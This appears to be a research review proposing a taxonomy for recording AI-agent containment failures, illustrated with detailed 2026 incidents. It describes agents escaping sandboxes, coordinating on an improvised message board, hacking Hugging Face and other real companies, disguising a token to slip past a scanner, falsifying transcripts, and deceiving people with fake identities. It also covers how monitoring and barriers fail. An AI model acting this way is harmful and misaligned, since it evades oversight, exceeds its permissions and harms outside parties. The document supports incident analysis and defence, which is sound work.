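An agent can self-propagate without moving the model's weights, by starting a second copy of its harness on another machine and connecting it to the same model through the developer's API. The developer can still cut off such a copy. Helper agents that the operator has allowed do not count as self-propagation. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models the spread of agents as a branching process, a standard model of how infections spread. If each agent asks to start *b* others and the harness approves each request with probability *p*, each agent produces *bp* new ones on average. The chain dies out if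 *p* is below 1/*b*. Above that threshold, it can keep growing even though the harness refuses some requests, and only a cap on the total number of starts is sure to stop it. If each agent asks for four helpers, the threshold is an approval rate of 25 per cent.

Some failures meet none of the four tests. An agent might stray through an open path into the developer's own network and go no further, or exceed its task scope inside the sandbox. The form therefore records the boundary crossed for every event, even if no class applies. A form that listed only the four classes would miss these failures, the same mistake that left incomplete inactivation uncounted.

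### How to code an event

A coder marks every class whose test an event meets, because one run can include a defeated sandbox, an intrusion into a company and a stolen model. Recording only one class would hide the other two.

Each class also gets a mark for whether the agent only attempted the act or achieved it. Researchers disagree about whether attempts should count. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, define loss of control by its observable external effect, so an attempt that the system blocks does not qualify. This makes their measurements easy to check, since a program can read the effect from the state of the environment. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, records blocked attempts separately and gives a reason in one equation:

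*e* = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope at a given step, *b* is the probability that such an attempt takes effect, and *e* is the resulting probability of escape. Counting effects measures only *e*, so it cannot show whether the agent behaved well or a barrier held.

Two evaluations in Bouke's review show that counting attempts rather than successes can change which model looks worse. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent. In the other, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92 per cent) and succeeded in three (12 per cent). The first model's success rate was more than three times as high, although the second model made attempts slightly more often. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke examined distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, even in part. Incident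 reports have the same weakness, because people usually write them after something has succeeded and leave out the earlier failed attempts.

The coder records the act separately from the model's presumed intent. Bouke counts any action aimed at a resource outside the permitted set, "regardless of intent", and Ying and colleagues base their labels on recorded effects instead of the model's account of itself. Intent is hard to establish, and similar damage can come from very different behaviour. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which covers the sandboxes where the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains its agents, describes one agent that tried to get round newly added access controls and others that crashed their machines through ordinary mistakes. The form has a field for presumed intent because intent may matter for retraining the model, but the entry never changes the class.

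A final field records the way out, with three possible values:

- Barrier defeated: the agent got past a working barrier.
- Path left open: the agent used an opening that the operator had not meant it to use.
- Access granted: the operator gave the agent the access, and the agent misused it.

If an agent crosses several boundaries, the coder fills in this field for each one. The closest published parallel is Bouke's list of what allowed each of 22 incidents to happen, including exposed credentials, wrong settings and "open egress", meaning an available route to the internet. Open egress appears in 19 of the 22. These include OpenAI's July incident, in which agents defeated the isolation; Anthropic's, in which a contractor had left the internet reachable; and AISI's, in which the testers had granted access. The code accurately describes where the agents ended up in all three, but an operator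 cannot tell from it whether to strengthen a barrier, check a setting or reconsider a permission. Raftari does separate OpenAI's defeated boundary from the unintended access at Anthropic and Google, and remarks that the popular label "rogue AI" offers little engineering guidance.

### An invented example

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a program on a test machine and forbids it to use the internet. The agent tries to get through the machine's network filter and fails. It then finds that the package server is misconfigured and forwards requests to any address. It uses the server to run calculations on a university's computers, which are for staff only but accept jobs without a password. It also tries to start a copy of its own harness there, with the same tools, but the copy never runs because the developer's API refuses connections from unknown addresses.

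| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundaries crossed | Task scope, sandbox, developer's network, outside world |
| Sandbox circumvention | Attempted |
| External resource use | Achieved |
| Weight exfiltration | No |
| Self-propagation | Attempted |
| Way out | Path left open, at the package server |
| Presumed intent | To finish the job faster, judging by the agent's notes |

If the package server had been set up correctly and the agent had broken through it, the classification would change to "achieved" for sandbox circumvention and "barrier defeated" for the way out. If the company had allowed internet use, the way out would be "access granted", and the agent would have violated only its task scope and the university's rules. The university would have suffered the same intrusion in all three versions.

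### Where the comparison with pathogens breaks down

A pathogen gets out when a barrier happens to fail. An agent can try one route after another until it finds a weak point. Joint guidance from three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), tells developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". (NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA protects civilian networks.) The number of tries therefore matters as well as the quality of the barrier. In Bouke's model, if the probabilities stay constant, the chance of escape within *K* attempts is

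(*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*^]

where *h* is the probability per attempt that the run ends for any reason, including success, escape or the agent giving up. If success and escape each have a 1 per cent chance per attempt and nothing else ends the run, the chance of escape is about 9 per cent after ten attempts and approaches 50 per cent as attempts continue. If the task is impossible and the agent never gives up, escape is the only ending left and becomes certain in the long run.

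The task thus affects the risk, and viruses have no real equivalent to this. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that tasks no model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely as solved ones to come up on the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. Barrier failure is still a valid category despite this difference, but a failure rate measured on easy tasks is weak evidence of the rate on hard ones.

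Agents also respond to instructions, which pathogens cannot do, so task scope has no counterpart among biosafety barriers. Ying and colleagues tested this kind of boundary by running five models through simulated office and computing jobs, each of which had a permitted way to finish. Long jobs exceed what a model can take in at once, so harnesses replace the earlier history with a summary. In a comparison with 100 runs per condition, agents never took a forbidden action when the summary kept the operator's prohibitions, but did so in 87 per cent of runs when it left them out. The forbidden action was technically available in both conditions, so the difference came from the written prohibitions alone. Written boundaries probably work better in a simulation with clear rules than they would in practice, but the result justifies recording task scope as a separate boundary.

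Theft remains a useful category for model weights, but a failed stock count can no longer define loss, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Recovering one copy also proves little, since others may exist. Copies of weights are identical, unlike generations of a virus, but the software around them can change. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes experiments inside isolated virtual machines in which an agent several times modified its own code after failed attempts to break into other machines or replicate.

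Logs can provide evidence of a containment failure, much as symptoms provide evidence of an illness. Biosafety rules need a category for potential exposure because contact often leaves no trace, but an operator with complete logs can look up what an agent sent and where. However, the logs may be incomplete, or nobody may read them in time. Raftari reports that Anthropic missed a fourth incident in its first review because the review had omitted some sessions. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), OpenAI says it first saw disallowed internet access in late May, about eight weeks before it disclosed the July incident. The classification therefore keeps potential exposure only as a "suspected" mark, which a coder removes once reliable logs show whether exposure occurred.

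An infection has an incubation period, so doctors know roughly how long to watch an exposed worker. Software can act at once or after any delay. Lu points out that stopping an agent may not stop the work it has delegated or scheduled, and that a program could even start a task because the agent's regular signal has stopped. Takashita counted six channels through which one coding agent's state could survive a reset, none of which was the network. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a more speculative scenario in which an agent hides its weights across many consumer devices, with a program to restart it when the authorities relax their controls. These delays have no typical length, so investigators cannot rely on a quarantine period and have to search for whatever the agent left behind. Lu notes that they may also be unable to undo changes to other people's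 systems.

| Biosafety category | Does it survive for AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Failure of a primary barrier | Yes, with a separate record of the way out |
| Release and exposure of outsiders | Yes; logs can often show whether contact took place |
| Potential exposure | In part, as a "suspected" mark while logs are missing or unread |
| Near miss | Yes, as an attempted act, and logs can capture attempts that nobody noticed |
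| Theft | Yes, although the original remains in place |
| Loss found by stock-taking | No |
| Onward transmission | Yes, including the threshold for growth |
| Incubation period and fixed quarantine | No |

### Other ways to sort the same events

Security researchers have built their own taxonomies of sandbox failures, mostly to improve the sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes each threat by its actor, its path, the boundary it violates, its target, its impact and the control against it. Its ten classes include outside attackers, dishonest insiders and compromised software suppliers. The taxonomy covers more kinds of actor than the four-class scheme but gives less detail about agents. Its class for a misaligned or malicious system under test includes hiding unsafe behaviour, misusing tools and escaping constraints, so the invented agent's whole trip would fall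 into that one class.

Singh and colleagues also separate containment breaches, which do harm outside the sandbox, from corrupted evidence, which makes a test result look better than it is. The four classes deliberately cover only breaches, because a misleading test score and an intrusion into a company need different investigations. For example, an agent may ruin an evaluation without leaving the sandbox by finding the answers in a file it should not read. The form would record a breach of task scope but assign no class.

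Other taxonomies cover one part of the scheme in more detail. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) presents a benchmark that groups weaknesses by system layer, which would subdivide sandbox circumvention. It also cites work from 2017 that divided AI containment into seven problems, including information leaks and the manipulation of people. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) matches a list of vulnerabilities to the July incidents and cautions that the matches illustrate its classes but do not independently validate them. The same caution applies to the four classes here, because the incidents used to test them also helped suggest them.

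Taxonomies of loss of control start from the consequences. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that published definitions conflict even on whether people must be unable to regain control. They propose three degrees of loss of control, from deviation to human extinction, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. The invented example would count as a deviation, as would many events involving entirely different boundaries. Gruetzemacher considers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the example would not qualify. Sorting events by their consequences makes sense for a government planning for emergencies, but it would not help an engineer find the faulty package server.

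Gruetzemacher divides the manageable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones. The two call for different responses, because an adversary adapts to countermeasures, while an accident may end when an automatic switch disconnects the systems involved. This is the best argument for including intent in the classes, but responders often have to act before they know which kind they face. The four-class form lets them immediately record what happened and add a judgement about intent later.

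Some losses of control involve no containment failure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a distinction from the *International AI Safety Report* between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust. In a passive case, the agent may never leave its permitted scope. Carlucci and colleagues treat loss of control inside a company as a state in which staff can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt the changes AI systems make. This state can develop gradually, without a single event to classify.

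The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes closest to an official alternative. It defines a super intelligence (SI) control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outside party is harmed. A near miss is an event that did not become such an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The invented example would count as an incident if the agency or company applying the definition judged the agent's actions significant.

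The agencies' definition covers some events that the four classes do not, such as unauthorised movements of physical machinery and policy breaches that stay in-house. It is also narrower in places, because "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed, for instance through commands hidden in a web page that the agent reads. The four-class scheme would still record these, because a boundary failed regardless of who gave the order. The definition also excludes theft of weights by a person without using an agent, which the scheme counts as weight exfiltration.

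## Sandbox circumvention

Before coding an event as sandbox circumvention, an investigator has to establish four facts, each with its own evidence: a technical barrier was in place around the agent, the barrier was working, the agent defeated it, and nobody with authority over the barrier had asked the agent to do so.

An agent that ignores an instruction to stay offline has left its task scope but has not circumvented the sandbox, because an instruction is not a technical barrier. Configuration records can show that a barrier existed, but the best evidence that it worked is a log entry showing that it blocked an agent's ordinary request to an outside address. A barrier can pass this test and still contain a flaw. An operator who could have patched the flaw but did not deserves more of the blame, though an agent that exploits it has still circumvented the barrier.

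The logs must also connect the opening to the agent's own actions. If an engineer turns off a network filter for maintenance and an agent then goes online, the agent has used a path that was already open. Many parties can give an agent orders, but a stranger who hides a command in a web page has no authority to lift the operator's restrictions. Neither does another agent, unless the operator has put that agent in charge of the test.

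### From a spreadsheet task to Hugging Face

The best-documented case began at OpenAI in May 2026 and ended in July inside Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and independent investigators published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

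OpenAI's agents ran in isolated containers. They got software packages through Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted as a proxy on its own research network. Some workloads also had filtered access to web pages, and OpenAI intended the others to have no route to the internet.

The first escape attempt that OpenAI describes took place on 8 May, during a training run unrelated to hacking. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox blocked, so OpenAI had mistakenly set an impossible task. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to reach the files through the package service and failed. On 12 May, an agent in another training run left a note on the service asking for a file it could not get. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using the package service as a message board.

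On 26 May, agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the package service, partly with information from the board. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some disallowed internet access, but the activity continued.

On 26 June, agents under test on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must build a working attack from a reported vulnerability in real software. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the service to leave messages for each other and to get into the network, but advised that the run could continue.

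Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken it over, and OpenAI switched it off. A rebuilt copy was running by 6 July with the known flaw closed off, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call staff had seen it on 27 June.

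Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and built a new message board the same day. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent got past them through the package service.

From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face using flaws in the company's systems and credentials they had found exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 workers in the production system that serves datasets and took full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code on one worker, they had administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked machines).

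Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its account, quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), the company had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the material, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking on its own data.

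Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator control of part of its research cloud. They had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the intrusion. This linked the agents to the intrusion, and OpenAI made the link public on 21 July. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model that drove most of the attack.

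Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the May sighting and the June alert among the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In June, the staff on call described the agents' behaviour correctly but did not treat it as a reason to stop the run. OpenAI has since started writing rules for such decisions. Its planned triggers for escalation include attempts to circumvent a boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert from its new monitors is false.

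Early accounts can also misidentify where containment failed. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that the models moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. The technical report instead identifies the package service as the main way out and describes the attacks on OpenAI's own cloud as separate activity that did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. Coders should therefore expect to revise entries they make in the first days.

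### Attempts, layers and permitted tools

Several episodes in this sequence are hard to code. The table applies the proposed scheme to them.

| Date | Event | Sandbox circumvention | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach blocked files through the package service | Attempted | None |
| 12–13 May | Agents exchange notes using credentials that OpenAI gave them | No | Access granted |
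| 26 May | Agents exploit a flaw to reach the internet | Achieved | Barrier defeated |
| 26 May | Agents with permitted web access use other people's credentials at Hugging Face | No | Access granted |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service | Achieved | Barrier defeated |
| 9 July | An agent takes over the machine around its sandbox, but network controls stop it | Achieved at the inner layer, attempted at the outer | Barrier defeated at the inner layer |
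| 9 July, later | The same agent gets past the network controls | Achieved | Barrier defeated |
| 19 July | Agents use a published flaw to take over a machine in OpenAI's cloud | Achieved | Barrier defeated |

An agent attempts circumvention when it looks for a way around a barrier, as the agent with the spreadsheet did on 8 May. Requesting a web page and getting an error does not count on its own, because the agent has only learned that the barrier exists. The sandbox held on 8 May, so there was no containment failure, but the attempt was still worth recording because agents got through the same service 18 days later.

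Training may have made later attempts more likely. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards after probing their surroundings for unintended ways to finish a task, and that this probing became more common during one training run. The research model behind most of the July activity had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available. An unrecorded failure in training can therefore help cause a later one in testing, and pathogen laboratories have no close parallel to this.

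On 9 July, the agent that took over the surrounding machine had defeated host isolation, but network isolation still held. A laboratory that defines an escape as reaching the internet would have recorded nothing at that point. Coding each layer separately shows that the inner barrier failed and the outer one held, both of which an engineer needs to know. The record also stays accurate if the agent later defeats the outer layer, as this one did.

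There is more disagreement about how to classify incidents involving permitted tools. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation from one another, so the message board crossed a boundary. However, OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the package service, and they wrote their notes without exploiting any flaw. The incident should therefore be classified as a breach of task scope, with "access granted" as the way out. But on 26 June, agents used the same credentials to gain administrator rights that nobody had given them, so they did defeat a barrier.

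In a case from OpenAI's review of its training runs, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site's interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights and used them to change the time. No working barrier stood between the browser and those rights, so a coder should record an open path rather than circumvention, even though the behaviour looks like hacking. The remedy is to take the rights away.

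An agent can also circumvent a barrier using only permitted tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the token to get past the scanner and stated this purpose in its reasoning. Each step could have looked acceptable by itself. But the scanner had already blocked an ordinary request, so the sequence as a whole counts as at least attempted circumvention.

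### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

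The investigators' evidence supports the fourth condition, that nobody with authority had asked for the escape. Each agent's instructions in ExploitGym were to use one specified vulnerability, with a warning that other approaches would fail. One agent also assigned work to hundreds of others, and some of those passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues think agents may have taken these assignments as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. That might help explain the behaviour, but it does not mean that anyone with authority had approved it.

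The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have been social engineering. Such restraint was rare. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

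Impossible tasks drove much of this activity. By OpenAI's count, the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has ever solved made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to calculate the secret "flags" that counted as answers. They did not submit these flags because they assumed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

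The two accounts differ on motive. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour is consistent with both, finding an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or earlier transcripts in 89. *Benchmark Contamination* treats it as disputed whether the intrusion reached an answer key. The disagreement about motive does not affect the incident's class, because the form records presumed intent separately.

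Wijk and colleagues also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made a command or its output appear different from what really happened. All the examples they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. An agent's transcript is therefore weak evidence of whether a barrier held. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends recording separately whether anyone monitored the boundary.

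The investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. The investigators took no fee and say they marked any important redactions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they found errors in its work. Their investigation covers almost nothing before 7 July or after 13 July, so the evidence for the episodes in May and June and for the compromise of OpenAI's cloud on 19 July comes mainly from OpenAI. The intrusion itself is better supported, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

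### The GitHub posting

OpenAI disclosed another circumvention on 20 July, the day before it confirmed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It had assigned an unreleased model, designed to work alone for long periods, to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's rules call for public submissions on GitHub. After an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and submitted its result publicly.

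This case meets all four conditions. The sandbox had restrictions designed to block outside access. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up, but this one found a vulnerability in an hour. The contest rules asked for a public post, but the organisers had no authority over OpenAI's sandbox, and OpenAI's instruction ruled the post out.

The harm was small but irreversible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which a third company was testing on the same contest.

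OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of this and similar incidents. It disclosed the pause in July, but it wrote on 20 July that it had begun restoring limited access several weeks before, so the pause came earlier. Counting by disclosure date would put the pause in the wrong month.

### The Mythos Preview test

Anthropic's best-known report of a sandbox escape appears in the system card, or testing report, for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026. The test placed an earlier version of the model in a sandbox that could reach only a few approved services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. Anthropic reports that the model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher.

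The model then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked, apparently to demonstrate its success. The sites were hard to find, but anyone could have read them. Anthropic called the posting the more concerning part of the episode. The company also wrote that the model had not fully escaped containment, because it never reached its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

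Press accounts blurred the two stages. A news report linked in *Incident 1613* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI failures, describes the internet access itself as unauthorised, although the simulated user had asked for it. The entry is more precise, covering only the unrequested posting and explicitly excluding the escape and the email. The database's editors created it on 30 July, nearly four months after Anthropic's disclosure.

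The same system card describes less dramatic events that fit the class better. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions, without being told to escape, to download data that would shorten its task. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and successes in about 0.01 per cent. In the terms of Bouke's equation, attempts were rare, but the barrier failed in about one in five of them. The method matched one that Mythos Preview had used when a tester asked it to escape.

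### Whether an instructed escape is an incident

The proposed scheme counts a breach as a containment failure only if the operator meant the boundary to hold. In the Mythos Preview test, the escape and the email are therefore test results, while the public posting is a containment failure. A coder would record the posting as external resource use, with "access granted" as the way out, because the tester had allowed the model online for a different purpose. The AI Incident Database makes the same distinction.

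There is still a case for counting the escape as an incident. The model reached the real internet, whose users had not agreed to take part in a test. Agents also used the same method in training without being told to, so the weakness mattered beyond the test. If the incident record left out all instructed escapes, an outside reader could miss evidence that a barrier in everyday use did not work.

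If escapes that testers ask for counted as containment failures, the laboratories that test their sandboxes hardest would report the most incidents, which would give them a reason to test less. Counting these escapes would also confuse what a model can do with what it does unasked. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests how different these can be. Before the model's first internal release, the company spent 24 hours testing for dangerous behaviour, including asking the model to steal weights, which it refused to do. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model for ordinary work.

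One compromise, borrowed from biosafety, is to record an escape that the agent was told to attempt as a defective barrier rather than a containment failure. British law can similarly require a report of a failed filter even when nothing escaped. The entry would list every other run that relied on the same barrier, and investigators would then search those runs for agents that had used the weakness without being asked.

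This approach works only if the instruction has clear limits. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. An order to attack one target does not authorise attacks on everything between the agent and that target. The Mythos Preview instruction was broader, but a strict reader could still argue that permission to send one message did not cover general internet access.

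Testers can avoid most of these arguments if their written list of boundaries also states what the agent may do after getting past each one and where it must stop. The outer barrier that Lu recommends belongs at that stopping point.

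## Use of outside systems and resources

An agent can harm people outside the laboratory without defeating any barrier. In late July 2026, an agent under test at AISI used an internet connection the institute had deliberately provided to try to trick strangers into running harmful code. A register that listed only sandbox circumventions would omit this case. The proposed scheme therefore has a separate class, external resource use, which depends on whether the agent had permission rather than whether it got past a barrier.

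### What agents use and how they get access

What the agent used determines what has to happen next, so it makes sense to divide the class into five kinds of resource:

- Systems: the owner has to find out what the agent read, changed or deleted.
- Credentials: the owner has to replace them, because anyone who finds the agent's copies can use them again.
- Computing power: the owner loses capacity and pays the bill.
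- Money: the owner or a bank has to trace the payments and try to reverse them.
- People's trust: somebody has to tell the people whom the agent deceived, since they may have acted on the deception.

A single run often involves several kinds of outside systems or resources, and agents usually use credentials to get something else. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly used credentials it had found online to access Census Bureau data on a US government site.

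An agent can exceed the access it was given, use access left open by mistake, or take access it did not have. A coder has to classify the access twice, once for how the agent left containment and once for how it entered the outside system, because the answers often differ. For example, an operator may accidentally leave a test machine online, and the agent may then use a stolen password to get into a company's system. The operator can fix the exposed test machine but not the stolen password.

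### Four intrusions through an open path

In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, its models broke into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the model in every prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company was monitoring the logs in real time, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. When Anthropic notified the organisations in late July, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

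One exercise had a fictional target with nearly the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the simulated target, discovered the real company online and broke in. It collected credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the alignment assessment Anthropic published in September, it also downloaded the users' email addresses and deleted an account in the most aggressive run. In all four runs, the model noted in its reasoning that the system was real but continued.

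In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software, so that the fictional company's machines would install it. It needed an email address to open an account, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for a number, including cryptocurrency, but eventually found an email provider it could use. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One firm's scanner still exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

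The third case involved an internal research model whose target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could now reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets. It broke into a company's systems, copied files and left a remote-control program behind. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the target out of scope and stopped.

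In July, Anthropic found this encouraging because the newest of the three models had behaved best, though it warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. The September assessment suggests that the good behaviour was luck. Researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, for up to ten further actions, and it broke off the attack in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. It might still have stopped later if each new action gave it another chance to do so, but Anthropic does not know whether it would have.

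A fourth case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to abandon it. The command for giving up did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it got onto the internet and gained administrator access to a third party's machine, where it collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

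A working way to end the task without penalty might have prevented this. When the researchers gave the internal research model one, the model used it in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. Any operator can provide this option with little effort, and it removes some of the pressure that an impossible task creates.

Anthropic describes the way out in all these cases as open. The Mythos 5 run is the hardest to code, because the model reached the internet with credentials it had found during the exercise, and the scheme normally treats using credentials that nobody issued as defeating a barrier. But the exercise consisted of finding and using such credentials, so the agent had permission to use them there. The operators mistakenly let these credentials also open a route to the real internet, so a coder should record a path left open. The companies at the other end had given no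 such permission. Their passwords were often weak, but a weak password is still a working barrier. Some of their services required no login, which counts as access left open by mistake.

### Deception over a permitted connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

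That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. Strangers can propose changes to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

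The agent also sent files and messages to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts.

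On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and they stopped every run within an hour. They detected it through general security monitoring, since AISI had built no monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and that people's vigilance had made the difference.

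A coder would record no sandbox circumvention and enter "access granted" as the way out. They would record external resource use as achieved, because the agents used GitHub accounts and approached real people. The attempt to insert the code failed. The owner clearly had not given permission, since GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service.

The operator's permission is harder to establish. AISI had not told the agents to use the connection only for downloads or to avoid social engineering, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. An agent that downloaded a tool and one that deceived a maintainer therefore had the same network settings and the same instructions. To show that the second agent exceeded its permission, an investigator has to rely on what AISI intended the connection for, which would be much easier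 if AISI had written this down beforehand.

### Forms that anyone can submit

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on its website. The model submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A department official told them that the department had processed none of the applications and that its systems had not been compromised.

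Stan (2026), citing the New York Times, notes in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the applications were incomplete. Cross, writing for a small news site, reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice version of the form, but went to the real one after the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. No other source confirms this account. If it is right, the model replaced a missing simulated target with a real one, much as the internal research model had done.

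A day later, Anthropic published a report on several kinds of unintended action. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used the police tip form to write that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. These rules did not prohibit submitting forms. The police had marked the tip as spam in July and did not investigate it, but they called the delay in telling them "unacceptable".

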